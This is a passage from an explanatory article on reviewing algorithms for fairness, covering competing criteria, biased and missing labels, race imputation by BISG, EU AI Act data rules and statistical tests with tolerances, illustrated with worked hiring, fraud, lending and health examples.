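The agency treats any two people with the same risk alike, but it is three times as likely to investigate an honest claimant in group B as one in group A. To equalize the false positive rates, it could investigate only 93 of the 300 higher-risk claimants in group B, which would miss about 83 more frauds. Or it could investigate 148 lower-risk claimants in group A, of whom about 133 would be honest. Those investigations would cost £44,400 and save about £15,000, and they wouldn't spare anyone in group B.

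The argument against requiring equal error rates rests on three premises:

1. The scores are accurate estimates of risk.
2. Each kind of mistake costs the same, whoever suffers it.
3. People with the same risk should get the same decision, whatever explains the difference in risk between their groups.

Accuracy is hard to establish because a score can only be as good as its labels. If investigators recorded honest mistakes as fraud more often in group B, the 40% figure would be too high for that group, and a calibration test against the same records would not reveal the error. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that biased labels have no easy solution. In criminal justice, they suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which are thought to be less biased than arrests for minor offences.

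A score can also be correct on average but too crude. Suppose payroll records would show that half of the claimants scored at 40% risk had a 70% risk and the other half a 10% risk. If the agency investigated only those with a 70% risk, it would investigate 45 honest claimants from group B, down from 180, and 15 from group A, down from 60. The false positive rates would fall to 5.6% and 1.7%, narrowing the gap from 15 percentage points to 4. Hellman regards better predictions as the most promising way to make an algorithm fairer.

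Sometimes a more accurate score requires information about group membership. In the COMPAS data from Broward County, women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that ignoring sex would lead a court to detain some women while releasing men who pose a higher risk. They note that Wisconsin uses separate risk assessment tools for women and men.

The harm from a mistake may also vary. An investigation that delays a payment by two weeks does more harm to a claimant with no savings, and if such claimants are concentrated in group B, a higher threshold for that group could be justified. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that unequal harms can justify different thresholds, although the law may not allow them.

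The last premise is a moral claim, and Hellman's parole board example challenges it. Two prisoners may pose the same risk, but one may do so because he was abused as a child. Corbett-Davies and Goel could reply that equal error rates are a poor remedy, because they apply to the whole group, whether or not a person's risk results from an injustice.

### The case for equal selection rates

Demographic parity does not depend on labels, which makes it attractive when past injustice has affected them. Its supporters can argue as follows:

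1. A difference in the recorded base rates results from injustice.
2. A decision that relies on this difference carries the injustice forward.
3. Equal selection rates prevent this.

The difference in qualification rates may exist only in the records. Suppose the hiring table counts 300 applicants in group B as qualified because past managers rated them highly, but 500 are really qualified. The screen selects 240 of the 300. If it treats the other 200 like everyone else with a poor rating, it selects 20% of them, or 40. Its real true positive rate in group B is then 280 / 500 = 56%, while the rate in group A is still 80%. A test against the records would miss this gap because it would show a true positive rate of 80% in both groups. Comparing selection rates would reveal a gap, since the screen selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B.

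Equal selection rates are a good remedy here only because the groups are really equally qualified. If group B had 400 qualified applicants, a screen with the same error rates in both groups would select 44% of its members, so requiring 50% would overcorrect. A reviewer who demands parity because the labels are biased is therefore assuming something about the true base rates, and should say what supports that assumption.

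The injustice may instead have affected the applicants themselves. If group B's schools were worse, only 300 of its applicants may be qualified even by a perfect measure. Selecting 500 would mean choosing at least 200 unqualified people. Hedden notes that many researchers reject demographic parity as a requirement because it ignores such differences.

Whether a review should require equal selection rates depends largely on what a positive prediction provides. Selecting equal shares of each group for a training course may help to undo the earlier injustice, because the course can give people the qualification they lack. This reasoning doesn't apply to a job that requires the qualification on the first day. In medicine, equal rates can be harmful. If a disease affects 10% of one group and 5% of another, treating the same share of each means missing patients in one group or treating healthy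 people in the other.

Hedden argues that social policy may be the best remedy when the cause lies in society. He compares this to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A government could keep the charge and cut taxes for people on low incomes. The weakness of this reply is that the employer who buys a hiring screen usually has no power over schools or taxes, and perhaps nobody will provide the compensation.

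Parity can also hide unequal treatment. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a model can favour a group on one input and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel out in the selection rates. Some members of the group would still gain and others would lose.

### Levelling down and minimum standards

Any rule that requires two numbers to be equal can be met by making the better one worse. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), argue that this often happens in practice. Their objection, in outline, is:

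1. Many methods for making classifiers fair reduce the gap between groups while trying to preserve overall accuracy.
2. Such methods can close the gap by performing worse for the group that the classifier serves better.
3. A change that harms some people and helps nobody does not make a product fairer.

With COMPAS, for example, a developer could match the higher false positive rate of Black defendants by raising white defendants' scores until the program wrongly flagged another 318 white defendants who did not reoffend. No Black defendant would benefit. Fleisher compares this kind of change to putting your head in the sand, which hides a danger without removing it.

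Defenders of equality might reply that such a change does help someone, because being treated worse than others can itself be a harm. Mittelstadt and colleagues take such harms, including stigma, seriously, but argue that researchers have not done the measurement needed to justify levelling down. Worse performance for one group can also help another when the number of places is fixed. If an employer has 880 interviews to give, each one it takes from group A can go to someone in group B.

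Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "minimum rate constraints", in which a reviewer sets a level of performance that the product must reach in every group, instead of limiting the gap between groups. Suppose a detector for an eye disease finds 90 of every 100 cases in group A and 70 in group B. The product could achieve equal true positive rates by missing 20 more cases in group A, but it could meet a minimum of 85% only by finding at least 15 more in group B.

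A developer could meet that minimum by lowering the threshold until the detector flagged almost everyone. The reviewer therefore needs a limit on false positives as well, for example:

true positive rate in every group ≥ 85%

false positive rate in every group ≤ 10%

Somebody has to choose these numbers, and a low minimum can excuse a large gap. A detector that found 99% of cases in group A and 86% in group B would pass. A reviewer can still report the gap and ask the developer whether a reasonable amount of work would narrow it.

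A strict minimum can also cause levelling down. If doctors without the detector find only 60 of every 100 cases in each group, rejecting it means missing 30 more cases in group A and 10 more in group B. A hospital might do better to use it and give patients in group B a further examination until the developer improves the detector.

### Matching the criterion to the harm

These arguments suggest choosing a criterion by asking what the product does to people. Four questions settle most of the choice.

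The reviewer should compare true positive rates if a positive prediction helps the person, and false positive rates if it harms them. Fleisher describes an example by Clinton Castro in which a program predicts which defendants will commit violence, as COMPAS does, but offers the people it flags free anger management counselling. Men have a higher false positive rate, but few people would call this unfair to men.

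**Who bears each kind of mistake?** In a police face search, a false match harms the person matched, so that person's group is the one to compare. Other mistakes harm people the classifier never assessed, such as victims of crime. The legal scholar Aziz Huq would add up the harms and benefits to a minority as a whole, including victims who belong to it. Hellman objects that a benefit to some members of a group does not make up for unfairness to others. On her view, the fact that an honest claimant's neighbours pay less tax does not compensate the claimant for being investigated.

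True positive rates, false positive rates and precision all depend on the labels. If the labels are doubtful, the reviewer should also compare selection rates and ask the developer to explain any gap.

The choice of criterion depends partly on whether the resource is limited. Minimum standards work well when it is unlimited, because serving one group better takes nothing from another. When the resource is limited, minimum standards may be impossible to meet. For example, an employer with 800 qualified applicants and 200 interview slots can interview at most 25% of those applicants, so it could not meet a minimum of 80%. A reviewer can still require that qualified applicants have the same chance of an interview in every group.

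Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in a longer version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, draw a similar contrast between diabetes tests, which doctors could offer to everyone, and college places. People broadly agree on what makes a good policy for diabetes tests but disagree about how a college should balance academic preparation against diversity. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that imposing a formal criterion on admissions can produce a class that is both less prepared and less diverse than one the college could otherwise have admitted. They would choose a policy by its consequences, though a reviewer who does this still has to say which consequences count, and for whom.

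The table applies the four questions to three products.

| | Hiring screen | Fraud flag | Disease detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a positive prediction | Helps: an interview | Harms: an investigation | Helps: a diagnostic test |
| Who bears the main mistake | Qualified people rejected | Honest claimants investigated | Patients whose disease it misses |
| Labels | Doubtful if they are managers' ratings | Doubtful if only investigated claims have them | Good if every patient had a reliable test |
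| Limited resource | Yes, interviews | Yes, investigators' time | Usually not |
| Main criterion | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates | Minimum standards for every group |
| Further check | Selection rates | Precision and selection rates | Calibration within groups |

The hiring screen meets the main criterion, with a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, but its impact ratio is 0.76. A reviewer who trusts the managers' ratings could approve it, while one who suspects that the managers underrated group B could reasonably refuse until the employer had better evidence of who can do the job. Two reviewers who both trust the ratings might still disagree about whether the employer should help offset unequal schooling.

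They should also consider how recruiters will use the results. Morgan and Pass (2019) prove in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* that unless base rates are nearly equal or the available information separates the classes perfectly, a classifier with nearly equal error rates can give a rational decision-maker a reason to treat groups differently. The hiring screen's precision is 80% in group A and 63% in group B, so a recruiter who wanted at least a 70% chance of meeting a qualified person would interview only the people it selected from group A. The employer could prevent this by hiding applicants' groups from recruiters or by interviewing everyone selected.

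The fraud flag fails its main criterion, with false positive rates of 6.9% and 22.2%. A reviewer persuaded by Corbett-Davies and Goel would approve it if the risk estimates were sound. One persuaded by Hellman would ask why more people in group B are high-risk, and might refuse to add to an existing disadvantage. Both should first ask whether payroll records could reduce the number of honest people investigated. The agency could also make a false positive less harmful by asking for a missing document before suspending payments. Hellman supports this kind of remedy, which the legal scholar Sandra Mayson proposed for criminal justice.

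Reviewers could agree to set minimum standards for the disease detector and still disagree about how high to set them, because a higher true positive rate usually means more needless tests. They might also disagree about using race as an input. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite research in which race made estimates of diabetes risk more accurate, but acknowledge that using it is controversial. One reviewer might accept race as an input if it helped the detector find more cases in the group with the lowest true positive rate, while another might insist that the developer look for the medical or social causes that race stands in for.

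## Whether the test data can be trusted

True positive rates, false positive rates, precision and calibration all compare predictions with labels, so bad labels can make an unfair product look fair. Demographic parity needs no labels, and Bargh and colleagues note that many legal and professional frameworks use it for that reason. It still requires a record of each person's group, which companies often lack.

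### A label that measures the wrong thing

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools.

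The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Its data included the algorithm's inputs and scores and the patients' later health records. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%. The algorithm did not use race, but at the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. The Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

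The label caused this gap. The manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year, and the scores were roughly calibrated for cost. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, so a reviewer who tested calibration against cost would have approved the product. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that Black patients received less care for several reasons, including poor transport, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases.

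To measure the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same inputs, again without race, and changed only what each model predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
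| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The study's best-known figures, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, come from a separate simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the difference in health disappeared.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among people with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

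The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of illness, because a condition appears in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. People who rarely see a doctor may look healthier than they are. Reviewers can guard against this by comparing the scores with several measures of what the product is supposed to predict, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with blood tests and blood pressure readings.

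### Labels that record biased judgment

Some labels are people's opinions. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that hiring algorithms often predict supervisors' ratings, which may reflect racial or gender bias. If supervisors consistently underrate one group, collecting more of their ratings won't remove the bias.

A reviewer can instead ask an independent assessor to judge a random sample again, without telling the assessor anyone's group or original label. In the earlier case, managers rated only 300 of group B's 1,000 applicants as qualified, although 500 were. The employer could give a practical test to a random 100 of the other 700 applicants. About 29 would pass, since 200 of the 700 are qualified.

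With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so the employer could conclude that the managers had overlooked between 140 and 260 qualified people. If the screen selects 20% of these people, as it does of all applicants with poor ratings, its actual true positive rate for group B is between 52% and 61%, not the 80% calculated from the managers' ratings.

The sample should include people from both groups, with good ratings as well as poor ones, because managers may also have overrated group A. Even then, the new assessor may share the managers' prejudices, or the practical test may favour people who have taken similar tests before. If the assessor and the managers agreed, their judgements would be consistent but could still be wrong.

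### People whose outcomes nobody learns

A lender has repayment data only for the people it lends to. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and employers face it too.

Suppose a lender wants to test a new classifier on 1,000 past applicants from each group. The lender had approved 800 from group A and 400 from group B, so it has labels only for them. The table also shows what would have happened to the rejected applicants, which the lender cannot know.

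| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in the past, and repaid | 600 | 300 |
| New classifier approves | 540 | 270 |
| Refused in the past, but would have repaid | 100 | 300 |
| New classifier approves | 40 | 120 |

Using the labels it has, the lender calculates a true positive rate of 540 / 600 = 90% for group A and 270 / 300 = 90% for group B, so the classifier seems to meet equal opportunity. But among everyone who would have repaid, the rates are 580 / 700 = 83% and 390 / 600 = 65%. The classifier is worse at recognising good borrowers among the people the lender used to refuse, and the lender used to refuse many more of group B's good borrowers.

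One remedy is to estimate the missing labels with a model that predicts them from people's other data, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) does. The estimates can be wrong if refused applicants differ from approved ones in ways the data do not show. In group B, 75% of approved applicants repaid. If the data showed no difference between approved and refused applicants, a model would predict that 450 of the 600 refused applicants would repay, when the real number is 300.

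A more reliable remedy is to approve some cases at random. If the lender had approved a random tenth of the applicants it refused, it would have made 60 extra loans in group B. About 30 of these borrowers would have repaid, and the new classifier would have approved about 12 of those 30. Multiplying by ten gives the 300 and 120 in the table.

To do this, the lender would have to accept about 30 bad loans in group B and 10 in group A, and wait until the loans were repaid or defaulted. The estimate would also be rough, because 12 out of 30 could easily have been 8 or 16. Some decisions, such as whether to release a violent defendant, are too dangerous to make at random.

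In fraud detection, the equivalent is to investigate a random sample of the claims the classifier did not flag. This can uncover fraud that has already happened, whereas nobody can discover later whether a refused borrower would have repaid. But most of the people investigated will be honest.

A reviewer who can't collect more labels can still calculate the best and worst possible results. The lender knows which of the refused applicants the new classifier would approve. Suppose it approves 60 of the 200 in group A and 180 of the 600 in group B. The true positive rate is lowest if none of those people would have repaid and all the others would have:

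lowest rate, group B = 270 / (300 + 420) = 38%

It is highest if the reverse is true:

highest rate, group B = (270 + 180) / (300 + 180) = 94%

For group A, the limits are 73% and 91%. The data are consistent with equal rates, but also with a large gap against either group. If we make the plausible assumption that the refused applicants whom the classifier approves are at least as likely to repay as those it rejects, the lowest possible rate for group B rises to 50%.

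*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to comparisons between algorithms. The missing labels must be the same for every algorithm. A reviewer who judges one product on the assumption that a refused applicant would have repaid must make the same assumption when judging another.

### Asking people which group they belong to

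The usual way to learn someone's group is to ask. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, used the race that patients had reported to the hospital. They counted patients who identified as Black in that group even if they also gave another race, so they could not study people of mixed race separately. A reviewer should choose such rules before looking at the results.

Many people decline to answer demographic questions, which is one reason so many of the New York hiring audits were incomplete. People who expect discrimination may be especially reluctant to answer, so those who do may not be typical of their group.

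US law generally prohibits lenders from asking applicants their race, except for mortgages, where it requires them to ask. For other loans, regulators and lenders therefore often guess applicants' race.

### Guessing race from surname and address

The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census figures on the race of people with a given surname and on where each racial group lives. For each group, the method multiplies two numbers:

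share of people with the surname who belong to the group × share of the group who live in the area

It then divides each result by the sum of the results for all groups to get a probability. Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that 0.04% of all Black people and 0.01% of all white people live in the area. The results are 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016 and 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006, so the probability that a resident with this surname is Black is 0.016 / 0.022 = 73%.

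BISG assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a racial group. This is not quite true, because relatives with the same surname often live near each other. BISG gives the wrong race for 15.1% of Florida voters, according to *STRATA* (2025), which proposes an alternative. BISG also often misclassifies members of racial minorities in affluent areas as white.

Errors like these can hide a gap. Suppose a reviewer guesses each applicant's group in the original hiring screen and mislabels 150 members of group A as B and 150 members of group B as A. If the mislabelled people were selected at the same rates as their real groups, the selection rate is 48.2% for people labelled A and 39.8% for those labelled B. The gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to 8.4, and the impact ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule.

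Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, give a general formula for two groups in the same area:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of "A" who are really B − share of "B" who are really A)

In the example, this is 12 × (1 − 0.15 − 0.15) = 8.4. The formula holds only if the outcome does not depend on name among people of the same race and address.

The gap can grow instead if the people placed in the wrong group are not typical of their true group. Suppose the 150 members of group B misread as A live in affluent areas and have a selection rate of 60%, while the 150 members of group A misread as B live in poor areas and have a rate of 20%.

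| People in the wrong group | Selection rate, "A" | Selection rate, "B" | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 38% | 12 points | 0.76 |
| 150 typical people from each group | 48.2% | 39.8% | 8.4 points | 0.83 |
| 150 successful people from B, 150 unsuccessful people from A | 56% | 32% | 24 points | 0.57 |

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) cites two mortgage studies in which BISG exaggerated racial gaps, and other lending studies in which it understated them. In research on small-business lending that *STRATA* cites, such errors distorted the gap in loan approvals by up to 43%.

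Xin and colleagues also linked the self-reported race of voters in North Carolina to car insurance premiums in their postcodes. Replacing self-reported race with guesses could make the gaps in premiums look smaller or larger. A reviewer therefore can't assume that the true gap is at least as large as the measured one. High overall accuracy doesn't rule out this distortion, because it depends on which people the guesses put in the wrong group.

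Reviewers can reduce the error by using the probabilities instead of assigning each person to the most likely group. Chasalow and colleagues tried both methods on Florida's voters. Assigning each voter to the most likely group overestimated the white share of voters by 5.8 percentage points and underestimated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities underestimated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

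An estimate can get a group's size right and still get the gap in outcomes wrong. Chasalow and colleagues use a further method, BIRDiE, to estimate the gap from the probabilities. Like the formula above, it assumes that names do not affect the outcome. That assumption may be reasonable for a benefits tool that never receives names, but it is doubtful for a résumé screen that reads them and may penalise some more than others.

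BISG also needs tables showing how many people of each race have each surname, which few countries publish. Chasalow and colleagues instead use lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write, and combine these lists with data on where the groups live. The lists alone would be misleading, since their list of Asian surnames included "Lee", but most Florida voters with that surname are white or Black. With the geographic data added, the method's estimates of gaps in outcomes were close to BISG's. The method also worked well on the religious sects of Lebanese voters, for which the tables BISG needs do not exist.

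### Counting groups without seeing anyone's answer

Some people might disclose their group if the employer could not see their answers. Cryptography makes this possible. Suppose an applicant's browser records group B as 1 and group A as 0. For a member of group B, it could send the random number 5,837 to the employer and −5,836 to an independent auditor. The two numbers add up to 1, but neither reveals her group. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which every number is equally likely, so that one half gives nothing away.)

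To count the selected members of group B, the employer and the auditor each add up their own numbers for all the selected applicants. They then add the two totals and get 380, without learning anyone's group.

Unlike BISG, this method adds no errors of its own, but it works only for people willing to answer. The employer and the auditor could recover every answer by pooling their files, and a total that covers only one person can reveal that person's group.

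Adding a small random number to each total helps prevent that, but makes results for small groups unreliable. An error of ten people would change group B's selection rate of 38% by only one percentage point, but would change the rate for a group of 50 applicants by 20 points.

### What EU law requires and allows

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets standards for the data that companies use to train and test the "high-risk" systems they develop, which include many tools for hiring, credit and public benefits. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Act's preamble applies these standards to labels too.

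Developers must also examine their assumptions about what the data measure, look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and identify gaps in the data. A developer that used the cost of care as a measure of illness would have to consider whether that was justified. But Article 10 does not specify a fairness criterion or a maximum difference between groups.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as hiring tools, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

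Testing for bias can also conflict with data protection law, which restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. These include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The omnibus added an Article 4a to the AI Act, which already applies and lets companies use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act previously gave this permission only to developers of high-risk systems. It now also covers organisations that use those systems, and developers and users of other AI, if the bias is likely to endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. All of them must meet six conditions:

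- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- The company limits re-use of the data and protects people's privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the company documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
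- Its records explain why it needed the data.

While the omnibus was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities supported its aim of making the Act more practical but warned against weakening the protection of personal data, Mondaq reports. The wider permission was one of their main concerns.

Guessing people's ethnic origin from their surnames would probably not avoid these conditions, because the guesses are still data about ethnic origin. The ban on access by other parties could make independent audits harder. Article 4a makes no exception for auditors, so a cautious company might calculate the results itself and give the auditor only the totals. Because of the deletion rule, a company that has corrected a bias may have to collect the data again before retesting the product.

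## Telling a real gap from chance, and finding gaps that averages hide

Even with accurate labels and a record of everyone's group, a reviewer sees only some of the people a product will be used on. A hiring screen that treats two groups alike will rarely select exactly the same share of each, because one group's applicants may happen to be stronger that month. The reviewer therefore has to work out whether a gap is larger than chance would often produce.

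The usual method is the two-proportion test. It assumes that both groups have the same underlying rate and calculates how far apart two samples of this size would typically be. In the hiring example, the screen selects 880 of 2,000 applicants, or 44%, so

standard error = √(0.44 × 0.56 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.022

z = (0.50 − 0.38) / 0.022 = 5.4

The standard error is the typical size of a gap due to chance alone, and z is the observed gap measured in standard errors. If the underlying rates are equal, z falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time, and such a result is conventionally called "statistically significant". Chance would produce a z as extreme as 5.4 less than once in ten million tests.

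Suppose only 50 people from each group applied, and the screen selected 25 and 19 of them. The selection rates are still 50% and 38%, and the impact ratio is still 0.76, but the standard error rises to 0.099 and z falls to 1.2. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time. These rates would be statistically significant only with about 130 or more people in each group.

A confidence interval is more informative, because it shows which gaps are compatible with the data. With n people in each group, the 95% interval is

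gap ± 1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50 / n + 0.38 × 0.62 / n)

With 1,000 people per group, the interval runs from 7.7 to 16.3 percentage points. With 50 per group, it runs from −7.3 to 31.3, so the screen could favour group B slightly or group A heavily.

These formulas assume that the people tested are a random sample of those the product will judge. The classifier may always give the same person the same result, so the chance lies in who applies. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, show that price audits often mistake where the chance comes from. Auditors typically fit an equation that predicts each price from risk factors and race, and treat whatever it doesn't explain as random noise. But a pricing algorithm always quotes the same price for the same profile, so the standard formulas can overstate or understate the uncertainty.

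Huang and Hooker tried a corrected formula on quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, looking for rating factors that stood in for race. The standard formula flagged none. The corrected one showed a statistically significant effect at all 34, and the effect was large enough to matter at 16. Because the data covered postcodes instead of individual drivers and relied on estimates of race, Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration, not a verdict on any insurer.

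### How many people a test needs

The power of a test is the chance that it will detect a gap of a given size if the gap exists. Reviewers commonly aim for 80%. Suppose a reviewer wants to be able to detect true positive rates of 80% in one group and 75% in the other. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives a power of 80%. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting a difference between 80% and 77.5% would take about 4,200 people per group.

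Only people with a positive label count towards these totals, as Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN*. If 30% of applicants are qualified, a reviewer needs about 3,600 applicants to find 1,090 qualified ones. If a disease affects 5% of patients, the reviewer needs about 21,800 patients to find 1,090 who have it. False positive rates are easier to test for such a disease, because most patients don't have it.

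Adding people from the larger group helps only up to a point. Even with an unlimited number of qualified people from group A, the reviewer in this example would need about 590 from group B.

The same arithmetic gives the smallest gap that an existing dataset can reliably reveal. The hiring table has 500 qualified people in group A and 300 in group B. With true positive rates of around 80%, the smallest gap that a test would detect 80% of the time is

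2.8 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 300) = 8.2 percentage points

Roy and colleagues studied how much this limit affects an audit, using simulated patients grouped in 15 ways, such as by income, insurance and housing. The correlation between the size of a gap and how often it was significant was only 0.56. It rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap detectable in the data. Whether an audit finds a gap significant therefore depends partly on how much data it has for the groups being compared.

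### Why "no significant difference" does not show fairness

With 50 applicants per group, a test would miss a real gap of 12 percentage points about three times in four. A vendor could truthfully report "no significant difference" after such a test, but a buyer would learn almost nothing about the product.

Roy and colleagues list three possible reasons for a clean audit: there is no disparity, the group is too small for the test to find one, or the audit examined the wrong features. The printed result looks the same in each case. In one of their simulations, a diagnostic tool given the wrong input columns failed to identify the cause of the disparity in any of the 48 cases and gave no warning.

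The mistake also appears in research on auditing methods. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, propose issuing a "certificate of fairness" whenever the confidence interval includes zero. The screen tested on 50 people per group would receive a certificate, although its interval also includes a gap of 31 points. Under this rule, a company can improve its chances of a certificate by collecting less data.

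Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because a gap so small that few people would object to it can be statistically significant. If a screen selects 50% of 100,000 applicants from one group and 49.5% of 100,000 from another, z is 2.2 and the gap is significant, but the impact ratio is 0.99.

### Testing against a tolerance

It is better to test whether the gap is small enough to accept. Before testing, the reviewer sets a tolerance, which is the largest acceptable gap, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval falls within it. Statisticians developed this approach, called equivalence testing, for drug regulation, where the maker of a new version of a medicine has to show that it works like the original. Huang and Hooker recommend it for fairness because it puts the burden of proof on the company, which cannot pass if it has too little data.

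They also recommend three verdicts. The product passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise, the verdict is "insufficient information". The table applies this rule to the hiring screen with a tolerance of five percentage points.

| Measure | Gap | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 12 points | 7.7 to 16.3 | Fail |
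| False positive rate | 0 points | −4.6 to 4.6 | Pass |
| True positive rate | 0 points | −5.7 to 5.7 | Insufficient information |
| Selection rate, with 50 people per group | 12 points | −7.3 to 31.3 | Insufficient information |

The screen's true positive rate is exactly 80% in both groups, but 800 qualified people are too few to show that the underlying rates are within five points of each other. This result also depends on the confidence level. The screen would pass a common form of equivalence test that uses a 90% interval, because that interval runs from −4.8 to 4.8 points here. The reviewer should therefore fix the confidence level in advance too.

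Showing that a gap is small usually takes more data than detecting one. If the true positive rates really are equal, the reviewer needs about 1,350 qualified people per group for an 80% chance of a pass at the 95% level. If the real gap is three points, which is still acceptable, the reviewer needs about 6,600 per group.

*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) describes how a company used this method on its own product. The software reads patients' records and recommends that a health insurer either approve a treatment or send the case to a person for review. The company compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases, using a tolerance of five points for the gap in error rates. It also required 80% power before concluding that there was no meaningful gap. Most comparisons passed. The measured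 gap by race was small, but the paper reports that comparison as inconclusive because too few records stated the patient's race.

The test counts wrong approvals and unnecessary reviews as the same kind of error, so opposite mistakes in two groups could cancel out. It also puts all non-white patients in one group, which makes the sample larger but could hide a problem that affects only some of them.

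### Proving a violation and missing none

When the tolerance falls inside the confidence interval, the right response depends on how the result will be used. Suppose the tolerance is five points, the measured gap is seven and the 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 10.9. A regulator who wants to fine the company cannot prove that the gap exceeds five points, but a safety team looking for early signs of trouble has good reason to investigate because it might.

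In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) build separate tests for proving a violation and for screening. The test for proving a violation keeps false accusations rare by reporting a violation only if a lower bound for the gap is above the tolerance. The screening tests miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms.

They test the method on COMPAS, whose higher-risk ratings were correct for 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received them. They find with 90% confidence that the gap in precision is at least 2.51 percentage points. That is enough to establish a violation if the tolerance is one point but not if it is three, so the result depends on the tolerance chosen.

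But the bound of 2.51 points is probably too high, because the calculation treats the 59% for white defendants as exact when it comes from only 854 people. Allowing for uncertainty in both figures lowers the bound to about 1.3 points with 90% confidence and 0.6 with 95%. The evidence of a violation at a tolerance of one point is therefore weaker than it looks.

### Justifying a tolerance

The result can depend on the tolerance, so the choice of tolerance should be justified. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, advises setting it before seeing the data and basing it on a practical requirement instead of a round number. Selvaraj and colleagues describe their five-point tolerance as the smallest difference that matters in their field.

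One way to examine such a claim is to calculate how many people the gap affects. If a hiring screen assesses 20,000 qualified applicants from group B a year, a gap of five points in true positive rates means that 1,000 fewer of them get an interview than if they passed at the other group's rate. An employer who would not defend that number in public should choose a smaller tolerance.

The reliability of the labels limits how small the tolerance can be. If a second assessor's judgements would change a group's true positive rate by two percentage points, a tolerance of one point is too small to test. The tolerance should be smaller when the rates are low, as they were for false matches by the British police's face recognition software.

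A strict tolerance may also require more data than are available. Showing that true positive rates of about 80% are within one percentage point of each other would take about 34,000 qualified people per group, even if the rates were equal. If the data are insufficient, the reviewer should report that rather than widen the tolerance until the product passes, which would defeat the purpose of fixing it in advance.

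### Gaps at the intersections of groups

A product can treat men and women equally on average, and two ethnic groups equally on average, and still disadvantage people who belong to a particular combination. Suppose a screen has these selection rates, with 500 applicants in each cell:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 40% | 50% |
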